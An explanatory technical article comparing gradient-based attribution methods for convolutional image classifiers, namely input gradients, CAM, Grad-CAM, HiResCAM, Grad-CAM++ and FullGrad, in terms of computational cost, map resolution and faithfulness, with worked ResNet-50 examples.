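# Gradient-based attribution for convolutional networks: computational cost, map resolution and validity

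## What do cost, resolution and validity mean for an attribution map?

An attribution map is an image-shaped array of scores for how much each location in an image mattered to a chosen output of a neural network. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the image and often call it a saliency map. A typical use is to check an image classifier. If the network labels a photograph "boat", the map marks the regions that supported the label. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from derivatives of the network's output, which requires access to its weights and internal values. Perturbation methods work without that access by altering the image many times and recording how the output changes.

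Gradient-based methods differ widely in how much computation they need and how much detail they give. Grad-CAM, which is widely used, uses a single late layer and produces a coarse map, while FullGrad combines gradients from every layer and produces a finer one. Whether the finer map is worth the computation depends on how one measures computation and detail, and on whether the extra detail accurately describes the network.

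### From image to class score

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a two-dimensional array called an activation map, so a layer with 64 filters outputs 64 maps, or channels. A simple nonlinear step usually follows, most often the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If the filter moves two positions at a time (a stride of 2), the output has half as many positions along each side. Pooling also shrinks maps. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, and average-pooling keeps the mean.

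*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier that is the running example here. The network takes a 224×224-pixel colour image. Its first layer, with stride 2, halves the grid's width and height, and a max-pooling layer halves them again. Three of the four stages that follow begin with another stride-2 step. The number of channels grows as the grid shrinks.

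| Part of ResNet-50 | Locations a side | Channels | Pixels per location | Values in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 | 3 | 1×1 | 150,528 |
| conv1 | 112 | 64 | 2×2 | 802,816 |
| conv2 | 56 | 256 | 4×4 | 802,816 |
| conv3 | 28 | 512 | 8×8 | 401,408 |
| conv4 | 14 | 1,024 | 16×16 | 200,704 |
| conv5 | 7 | 2,048 | 32×32 | 100,352 |

The fourth column gives the spacing of the grid. Each value depends on a wider area than its own cell, because the filters overlap and their reach grows with every layer. After conv5, the network averages each channel over its 49 locations, and a final layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores, or logits, one for each category. Logits are unbounded, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one.

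### The input-gradient map

The forward pass computes the class scores from the image. The backward pass starts from one class score and applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute the derivative of that score with respect to the activations, which are the values inside the network, and finally the pixels. Each derivative is the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel, or that activation in a layer such as conv5, alone changed by a tiny amount. A method can end the backward pass at whichever layer it needs, called its target layer.

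The simplest gradient-based method goes all the way back to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear classifier, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as a list of pixel values. There the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters to class $c$. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

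$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and the map uses the largest absolute value. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score rather than the probability. They pointed out that when they synthesised images to maximise a class, its probability could rise simply because the scores of other classes fell.

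Taking absolute values discards the sign of the derivatives. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) observes that a ball gives negative derivatives when it is dark on a bright background and positive ones when it is white on a dark background, which is a decent reason to ignore the sign. However, the resulting map shows only where the class score is sensitive, without distinguishing pixels that raise it from pixels that lower it.

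These maps carry information about an object's position. Simonyan and colleagues used them to produce bounding boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and had an error of 46.4%. The winner had an error of 29.9%, but their network was trained only on image labels and the winner's was not. Their result also depended partly on a colour-segmentation step, which they added because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

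The input-gradient map has one value per pixel, so it is as fine as a map of the image can be. It is also speckled, and researchers have disagreed about why. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the speckle might accurately show that scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. Another possible cause is saturation, where a feature has a large effect on the score overall but a small derivative at this image because the score has levelled off. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over very small changes to the image. They followed one pixel's derivatives along a short path from an image to a copy that no person could tell from the original. The derivatives changed sharply along the path, even though the network classified every image on it correctly.

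Later work located a source of the pattern in the layers that shrink the maps. Max-pooling sends the gradient only to the largest value in each window and gives the others zero. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that high-frequency variation in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step of a ResNet50. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, and the curve diverged clearly when average-pooling replaced max-pooling. The network tested had max-pooling between its blocks, whereas the original ResNet-50 has a single max-pooling layer and otherwise shrinks its maps by striding. Striding also leaves a pattern, as *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) shows with a 2×2 filter that has three weights of 1 and one of −1. When the filter is applied to a uniform image at stride 2 and the outputs are summed, the gradient is −1 at one pixel in every four and 1 elsewhere. ResNet-50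 also has an extreme case of striding, convolutions with a 1×1 filter and stride 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that only a quarter of the input locations to these convolutions receive any gradient, always on the same grid.

The speckle is strictly correct as a derivative, and a value that loses in max-pooling has no effect on that layer's output when it changes by a tiny amount. A better objection is that such detail reflects the network's internal structure and reveals little about how the network responds to larger changes. Muzellec and colleagues have some evidence for this. They filtered the high frequencies out of the gradient and used the rest to predict the output for slightly altered images. The error was close to that of the full gradient and well below that of shuffled or random gradients. I would not call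 the question settled. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes features of the model, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) calls pooling only the likely cause of the weak results of gradient methods on convolutional networks.

### Cost

The most portable measure of computational cost is the pass count, the number of forward and backward passes a method needs for one image. It does not depend on the machine, but it also does not reflect the size of each pass. Counting arithmetic operations does. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports 3.8 billion multiply-adds for a forward pass of ResNet-50. The gradient of a convolution is also a convolution, with the filter flipped, so a backward pass to the pixels takes roughly the same number, and an input-gradient map takes roughly 7.6 billion in total.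 A backward pass that ends at a late layer takes fewer.

Memory matters because the backward pass reuses results of the forward pass. The gradient through a ReLU depends on which inputs were positive, and the gradient through max-pooling depends on which position held the maximum. The program has to store this information for each layer until the backward pass reaches that layer. Early layers take more memory because their outputs are larger. In the table above, the output of conv2 has eight times as many values as the output of conv5.

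Users notice running time, but it is the hardest figure to compare across studies because it depends on the processor, the software and the batch size. A method that needs fifty passes can process many altered copies of the image in parallel, which saves time but uses more memory. Muzellec and colleagues timed their methods on 100 ImageNet images with one Nvidia T4 graphics processor and found gradient methods much faster than perturbation methods, which need hundreds or thousands of forward passes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a perturbation method that repeatedly hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the probability the network still gives to the class.

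### Resolution

Grid resolution is the number of locations a method computes separately, before any enlargement. The displayed heatmap doesn't show this number, because it nearly always has as many pixels as the photograph beneath it. For the input-gradient map on ResNet-50, grid resolution is 224×224, or 50,176. For Grad-CAM at conv5 it is 7×7, or 49, and the software then enlarges the map by interpolation so that each computed value covers about a thousand pixels. The interpolation formula produces all of the enlarged map's smooth contours, including any that seem to follow an object's outline.

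Grid resolution limits how much detail a map can show, but a map may show less. For example, a layer that passes no gradient to three quarters of its input can produce a large grid that is mostly empty. Colour scaling also affects how sharp a map looks. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels have far higher gradients than the rest, and that maps may look almost entirely black unless values are capped at about the 99th percentile.

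### Faithfulness, localisation and sanity

Validity covers several properties that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how closely a map reflects what the model used. Localisation is the degree to which the map falls inside an object or region that a person has labelled. A sanity check tests whether the map changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, warn that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful, and that a faithful map can reveal the model's reliance on an unwanted shortcut.

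An attribution map can be faithful to a classifier and still localise the object badly. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compared two classifiers on photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. One, an older design built on Fisher vectors (statistical summaries of local image features), recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. The other, a deep network, used the outline of the boat. A faithful map of the Fisher-vector classifier should therefore highlight the water and miss the boat. It would fail a localisation test, while a map that wrongly highlighted the hull would pass. The same classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark, which, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), organisers and participants of the Pascal VOC challenge had overlooked for years. Finding such errors is a major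 reason for using attribution maps, and a method chosen only for its localisation could hide them.

Sanity is a separate requirement that a map depend on the network it is meant to explain. A Sobel filter, which detects edges, will trace a boat's outline without using any network, and the result may look like a good explanation. A map that stays much the same when the network's weights are randomised may also show little about what the network learned.

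Faithfulness is the property most users care about and the hardest to measure, because nobody has the correct map to compare against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe the problem as having too many unknowns, since the network gives one score, the map has one value for every input feature, and infinitely many maps fit. Completeness, the requirement that the attributions account exactly for the output, rules out some maps but still leaves infinitely many. A map can be tested by removing the pixels it marks as important and checking whether the output falls, but removal also damages the image, which can itself lower the output.

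### The measures

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two removal tests that have become standard. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant value, highest-scoring first, and plots the probability of the class as pixels are removed. A small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. They chose the blurred start because a patch pasted on a blank canvas can mislead a classifier, which might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, which matters a lot when comparing maps with different grid resolutions. Some studies, including one by Muzellec and colleagues, subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the difference faithfulness.

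Remove-and-retrain accounts for the damage by training new networks on the altered images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image before retraining. The better the map, the more accuracy should fall. To show why retraining matters, they also replaced 90% of the pixels at random. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

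Remove-and-retrain takes a lot of computation because it trains five new networks for each method and each level of removal, and it measures those networks instead of the one the map explained. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), the paper that introduced FullGrad, adds that a retrained network can pick up cues from the positions of the missing pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. Keep-and-retrain instead keeps the highest-scoring pixels, replaces the rest and retrains, so a good map preserves accuracy.

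The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), measures localisation. It counts a hit if the map's highest point lies on the labelled object, then reports the share of hits, averaged over categories. It ignores the rest of the map, so a 7×7 map and a pixel-level map score the same if both peaks lie on the object.

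## How does Grad-CAM work, and why is its map coarse?

Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which uses no gradients. CAM works only on networks with a particular kind of final layer. ResNet-50 has this kind of layer, and the two methods give the same map on it.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, started from classifiers that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation at row $i$, column $j$ of channel $k$ in the last convolutional layer, $Z$ the number of locations (49 in ResNet-50), and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The class score is

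$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) + b_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\right) + b_c$$

Both expressions add up the same products in a different order. The network averages each channel and then applies the weights. Applying the weights first gives a separate score for each location, and these scores form the CAM map:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

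If a channel responds to dogs' muzzles and has a large weight for "boxer", it raises the boxer map wherever the network detects a muzzle. The average of the map plus the bias $b_c$ equals the class score, so CAM satisfies completeness except for the bias. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

Many classifiers of the time ended in several fully connected layers instead, where each output depends on every input and no single weight links a channel to a class. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a convolutional layer, global average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the modified network further on ImageNet. This raised the top-1 error of the VGGnet classifier from 31.2% to 33.4%. The loss of accuracy is small, but the map explains the modified network, which is little help to someone who needs to explain a classifier already in use.

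### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the weights of the linear layer with averaged gradients, which any differentiable network can supply. The method has five steps:

1. Run a forward pass and keep the activation maps of the target layer, normally the last convolutional layer.
2. Choose a class and run a backward pass from its score to the target layer. This gives a derivative for every activation.
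3. Average the derivatives over each channel to get one weight per channel: $$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$
4. Multiply each activation map by its weight, add the results and set negative values to zero: $$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$
5. Enlarge the map to image size, usually by bilinear interpolation, and rescale it for display.

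Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation by drawing boxes around the highlighted regions of ImageNet pictures, and found that removing the ReLU in step 4 raised the top-1 error from 59.65% to 74.98%. They attribute this to negative values, which tend to fall on objects of other classes. The ReLU also removes evidence against the class, so a blank area could mean that the location was irrelevant or that it lowered the class score. Reversing the sign of the gradients produces a separate map of the regions that lower the score.

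For a network that CAM can handle, the derivatives in step 2 are simple. The class score depends on each activation only through the channel's average, so

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

at every location. Averaging 49 equal numbers changes nothing, and $\alpha^c_k$ is therefore $w^c_k/Z$. The Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by $Z$, with negative values set to zero. The constant disappears when the software rescales the map.

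Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 at conv5 takes hardly more computation than classifying the image. The backward pass covers only the pooling and the linear layer, and the weighted sum takes about 100,000 multiplications (2,048 channels times 49 locations), compared with 3.8 billion multiply-adds for the forward pass. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, the backward pass goes through all three but still stops at the last convolutional layer.

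Grad-CAM's main advantage over CAM is that it doesn't require modifying the network. On VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues measured a top-1 localisation error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM, against 57.20% for CAM on the modified network. CAM had a slightly lower top-5 error, at 45.14% against 46.41%. Grad-CAM also works for outputs other than class scores, such as a caption or the answer to a question about an image.

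### The 7×7 grid

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues calculate in *CAMERAS* that interpolation generates 99.9% of the displayed map when Grad-CAM's 49 values at conv5 of a ResNet are enlarged to 50,176 pixels. Bilinear interpolation sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest computed values. If only one of the 49 values is high, the map shows a smooth blob up to 64 pixels across, whatever the shape of the object. Enlarging the map also assumes that each location in the last convolutional layer corresponds to the patch of the image directly under it. This is only approximately true, because each activation depends on a wider area.

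A coarse map is good enough for some purposes. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The classifier reached 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14×14 grid, and a face fills several of its cells, so the map could reveal the problem without fine detail.

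Grad-CAM has more trouble locating thin objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used its maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the method missed some bicycles, and they suggested that the 14×14 grid was too coarse to capture them. They tried to add detail with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient map.

Zhou and colleagues had already tried to get a finer grid by changing the network. They removed some late layers from the classifier GoogLeNet, which increased the grid before its pooling layer from 7×7 to 14×14. The top-5 localisation error fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, while the top-5 classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. They credited the finer grid for the better localisation, but the modified network also had a new convolutional layer and further training, so the comparison does not isolate the grid's effect.

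### Why not use an earlier layer?

Grad-CAM can be applied to any convolutional layer, and earlier layers have finer grids. A map from conv2 of ResNet-50 would have 3,136 values and make outlines much easier to follow.

Grad-CAM works less well at early layers because their channels respond to features that many classes share. A conv2 channel might respond to diagonal edges, which occur on a cat's stripes and on the collar of the dog beside it. Grad-CAM gives the whole channel one weight, so it highlights or suppresses both sets of edges together. A single weight works much better for a late channel that responds to cats' ears, because that channel is mostly inactive on the dog.

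Selvaraju and colleagues found that, with AlexNet (an early ImageNet classifier) and VGG-16, maps for "tiger cat" became steadily worse when computed from earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps located the cat and the dog correctly throughout the last set of blocks, which share one grid size, but failed in earlier sets with finer grids. They report similar trends for 18-layer and 50-layer ResNets. The evidence is example pictures rather than localisation scores, but the change in them is large. Eshghi and colleagues add that gradients can be noisy in shallow layers. LayerCAM, a later method, weights each location separately so that it can use those layers.

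### What averaging the gradients loses

Grad-CAM's map is coarse because its grid has only 49 values, which limits how finely it can divide the image. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a 2026 paper on a newer CAM variant, attributes the coarseness to the averaging of gradients. Averaging does discard spatial information and can make the values on the grid wrong, but removing it would not add values to the grid.

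A single channel with four locations is enough to show how. Let its activations and gradients be

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mean gradient is −0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the activation of 4 by −0.5 to get −2, and the ReLU sets this to 0, so the map is blank. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead gives 4 in the top-left corner. This second map explains the image better, because the only active location has a positive gradient, so lowering its activation slightly would lower the class score. The three negative gradients show how the score would change if the channel became active elsewhere.

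Grad-CAM can also highlight a location that counts against the class. If every gradient has the opposite sign, the mean is 0.5 and Grad-CAM gives the top-left corner a score of 2, although the element-wise product there is −4.

Errors like these might cancel out in a real network, which has hundreds or thousands of channels. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this with a network that could not use part of its input. They modified VGG-16 so that its first fully connected layer ignored the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last activation maps, then trained it on ImageNet to a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%. Because filters overlap, some information from the lower part of the image still reached the top five rows of the maps, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output.

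Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of that strip. The gradient is zero in the blocked rows but not in the top five, so the channel average is usually not zero. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by this average, including the activations in the blocked rows. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give exactly zero there.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a related result for a small network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer, followed by a linear layer that does not use the lower half of the activation maps. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the underlying image patch is not entirely black, even in the unused half. The theorem covers only untrained networks, whereas the experiment tested a trained one. Neither result applies to ResNet-50 at conv5, where global average pooling gives all 49 locations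 the same influence, so the network cannot use only some of them.

### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging step. HiResCAM multiplies every activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. HiResCAM uses the same forward pass and partial backward pass as Grad-CAM, and the remaining arithmetic is negligible in both. The name, short for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping, is a little misleading because HiResCAM keeps the variation in the gradient within each channel but does not change the grid resolution.

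Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights exactly the locations that raise the class score if the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the target layer is the last convolutional layer. The class score is then a bias plus a weighted sum of that layer's activations, with a separate weight for each channel and location. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is its weight, so each product of gradient and activation is one term of the sum. The whole map therefore adds up to the class score minus the bias.

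This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the last step of the computation. It does not extend to pixels, because the proof takes the activations as given and does not establish which parts of the image produced them. As Draelos and Carin state, there is no guarantee outside the two conditions.

| Network and target layer | Example | Same map from Grad-CAM and HiResCAM? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
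| Global average pooling, then one linear layer; last convolutional layer | ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | Yes, after rescaling | Both methods |
| One fully connected layer without pooling; last convolutional layer | Draelos and Carin's modified ResNet-34 | Generally no | HiResCAM only |
| Several fully connected layers; last convolutional layer | VGG-16 | Generally no | Neither |
| Any of these networks; earlier layer | conv4 of ResNet-50 | Generally no | Neither |

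The first row covers many of the classifiers people use. For ResNet-50 at conv5, replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM has no effect, because the gradient is already the same at every position within a channel. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) describes the differences between the two methods on images made from malware files as negligible, and predicts larger differences at intermediate layers.

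Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would have given identical maps on standard ResNets and DenseNets, so Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. They trained these on PASCAL VOC 2012 and compared the maps on 1,449 validation images. Their first measure was the distance between each map and the locations the network used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for all 20 classes, which follows from the proof that its map is itself the reference. Grad-CAM's average distances ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, which shows that the two methods differ on trained networks, and more for some classes, such as airplanes, than for others.

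Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the labelled object more than HiResCAM's did. Draelos and Carin measured the overlap between map and object as a share of their combined area, using the best threshold for each method, class and network. On the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM averaged 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%. On the DenseNet variant, the figures were almost equal, at 29.4% and 28.9%.

They also showed 250 pairs of maps to crowd workers, who did not know which method had made which map. Five workers answered three questions about each pair. For most classes, workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, for example, they chose Grad-CAM as more focused 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%. Potted plants were an exception, as workers usually found the HiResCAM map bigger.

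Draelos and Carin conclude that Grad-CAM tends to highlight areas beyond the locations the network used, which happens to cover more of the object. They reject overlap with an object as a test of correctness, because a network may rely on the background. Their argument is convincing for these two networks, because the proof establishes what the last layer used, but it is weaker support for their broader advice to replace Grad-CAM. They also give examples from chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or body wall for a lung abnormality and HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but a few chosen examples cannot show how often that happens.

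### Does averaging reduce noise?

Jalwana and colleagues agree that one weight per channel discards useful information, but they warn against using the raw gradients instead. A small change in the activations might change a gradient enough to give a location a misleading weight. Averaging dampens such changes, which is a reason to keep it. If the errors at 49 locations were independent and equally large, the error in their mean would typically be a seventh as large. The errors in neighbouring gradients are probably not independent, so the real benefit is likely to be smaller.

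Gradient noise is not a concern where HiResCAM has its guarantee, because the gradients there are fixed weights that do not vary with the image. The noise objection applies to networks with several fully connected layers and to earlier target layers, where gradients do change from image to image. HiResCAM has no guarantee in those cases, so the choice between it and Grad-CAM has to rest on experiments.

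There is little direct evidence that averaging the gradients makes Grad-CAM more robust to noise. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the largest gradient in each channel instead of the mean, the localisation error rose only from 59.65% to 59.96%. They suggested that the maximum is less robust to noise. *CF-CAM* (2025) reports that when noise was added to the gradients of four CAM methods, Grad-CAM's maps changed the most, which shows that averaging does not make Grad-CAM especially robust. The test did not include HiResCAM, which skips the averaging, so it leaves open whether Grad-CAM would do worse without averaging.

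### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ still uses one weight per channel but calculates it differently. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) designed it because Grad-CAM often highlighted only part of an object and could miss some objects when a picture contained several of the same class. They traced both problems to Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients over all locations. Suppose three channels are active at 15, 4 and 2 of 80 locations, with a gradient of 1 wherever they are active and 0 elsewhere. Their Grad-CAM weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so whatever activates the third channel almost disappears from the map.

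Their solution uses only positive gradients and gives each its own coefficient:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

The formula for the coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ contains second and third derivatives, but it simplifies so that one backward pass is enough to compute them. The amount of computation is therefore about the same as Grad-CAM's, as is the grid resolution of the map.

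*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) found that the coefficients in Grad-CAM++ have very little effect. Their derivation has far more unknowns than equations, and it treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. When Lerma and Lucas ran VGG-16 on 10,000 images, most of the non-zero coefficients were close to 1/2. Rescaling the map removes a constant factor, which leaves Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. A few coefficients were extreme, with one below −1.3 million, because the denominator in the formula can come close to zero.

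Removing negative gradients helps in the four-location example above, because the mean gradient becomes 0.25 and the top-left corner gets a score of 1 instead of 0. If the signs of the gradients are reversed, removing the negative ones makes the map worse. The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and a location that lowers the class score gets 3 instead of 2.

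## How does FullGrad add up gradient maps from every layer?

On a network with one fully connected layer, the values in the HiResCAM map at the last convolutional layer add up to the class score minus a bias. FullGrad extends this decomposition back to the pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, by Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret, introduced the method and proved that the class score of a ReLU network splits exactly into a term for the image and a term for each bias in the network. In a convolutional layer, the bias terms have positions, so they form maps. FullGrad processes the maps from all convolutional layers and adds them up, but the processing discards most of the information that made the split exact.

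### Splitting the class score

Let $f(x)$ be the class score for an image $x$, and suppose first that the network has no biases. Doubling every pixel value doubles every weighted sum in the first layer. It also doubles the output of the ReLU, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and the same goes for pooling and for every later layer. The class score therefore doubles too. Any positive factor works in the same way, including $1+\epsilon$ for a tiny $\epsilon$:

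$$f(x) + \epsilon f(x) = f\big((1+\epsilon)x\big) \approx f(x) + \epsilon\,\nabla f(x)^T x$$

The right-hand side is the usual linear approximation. Equating the first and last expressions gives $f(x) = \nabla f(x)^T x$, so the class score is the sum of each pixel's value times its derivative.

Biases break this rule, because they stay the same when the image gets brighter. Srinivas and Fleuret restore it with a standard trick, which treats each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The rule then applies to the pixels and the extra inputs together:

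$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

Each product in the second sum is a bias-gradient. A small network with two inputs shows the arithmetic:

$$f = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 3) + 0.5$$

At $(1, 1)$ the first ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, while the second receives −2 and outputs 0. The output is therefore 6.5.

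| Part of the network | Value | Derivative of the output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Bias in the first ReLU | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias in the second ReLU | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Output bias | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 6.5 |

The inputs contribute 3 to the output of 6.5 and the biases contribute the other 3.5, so a map of gradient times input would leave out more than half of the output.

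Srinivas and Fleuret also apply the split to saturation. Their example is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 but the derivative with respect to $x$ is zero, so the split assigns the whole output to the outer bias. They prefer this to methods that compare the image with a baseline, such as a blank picture, because those results depend on the baseline. The split's terms add up to the output, but they don't help a user who wants to know why the output is 1 instead of 0, because $x$ gets no credit even though its increase caused the change.

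### Biases in a convolutional network

A convolutional filter adds the same bias at every position, but the class score has a different derivative at each one. If $z^k_{ij}$ is the output of filter $k$ at row $i$, column $j$, before the ReLU, the bias-gradient there is

$$b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z^k_{ij}}$$

The resulting map has the same grid as the layer. Because $z^k_{ij}$ depends only on a patch of the image, Srinivas and Fleuret interpret the map as the importance of groups of neighbouring pixels. But the gradient also depends on which later ReLUs are active, and therefore on the rest of the image. The bias is constant across the channel, so all the spatial variation in the map comes from the gradient.

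Networks such as ResNet-50 have few explicit biases because they use batch normalisation, which standardises each channel with a mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ collected during training. At test time it computes

$$\gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}\,z + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}\right)$$

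where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The part in brackets does not depend on the image, so it acts as a bias. It can be large even if $\beta$ is zero. Srinivas and Fleuret call such constants implicit biases and found that they are often much larger than the explicit ones. A program that reads only the parameters labelled "bias" will therefore get the wrong total.

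Activation functions other than the ReLU also create implicit biases. For instance, at an input of 0, the sigmoid function outputs 0.5 with a slope of 0.25. Slope times input is 0, so the implicit bias is 0.5. Unlike the constant from batch normalisation, this bias changes with the image.

Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, measured how much biases matter in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. Setting all biases to zero ruined the accuracy of the networks with batch normalisation but had little effect on VGG-16, which has no batch normalisation. The paper also generalises the split to start at any layer. The class score then equals the sum of activation times gradient at that layer, plus the bias-gradients of all later layers. In the small network above, the two ReLU outputs contribute 2×3 and 0×(−2), and adding the output bias gives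 6.5 again. HiResCAM uses the same products of activation and gradient.

For a photograph of a gazelle, ResNet-50 gave a class score of 18.3, but the sum of activation times gradient was negative at many layers. For each of those layers, the biases that come after it must have contributed more than the entire class score. An exact account of ResNet-50 would be seriously wrong without them, though exactness is not necessarily what makes a map useful.

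### From bias-gradients to one map

FullGrad adds the image term and the bias-gradients of every channel $k$ in every convolutional layer $l$:

$$S(x) = \psi\big(\nabla f(x) \odot x\big) + \sum_l \sum_k \psi\left(b_{l,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z^{l,k}}\right)$$

The function $\psi$ stands for post-processing. In full, the method works as follows:

1. Run a forward pass and choose a class score.
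2. Run a backward pass to the pixels and keep the gradients at every convolutional layer, reading them after batch normalisation if the layer has it.
3. Multiply each channel's gradients by its bias, including any implicit bias, and multiply the gradients at the pixels by the image.
4. Take absolute values, then rescale each channel to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range.
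5. Enlarge every map to image size with bilinear interpolation and add them all up.

FullGrad takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as an input-gradient map, but it also needs memory for the gradients of every layer.

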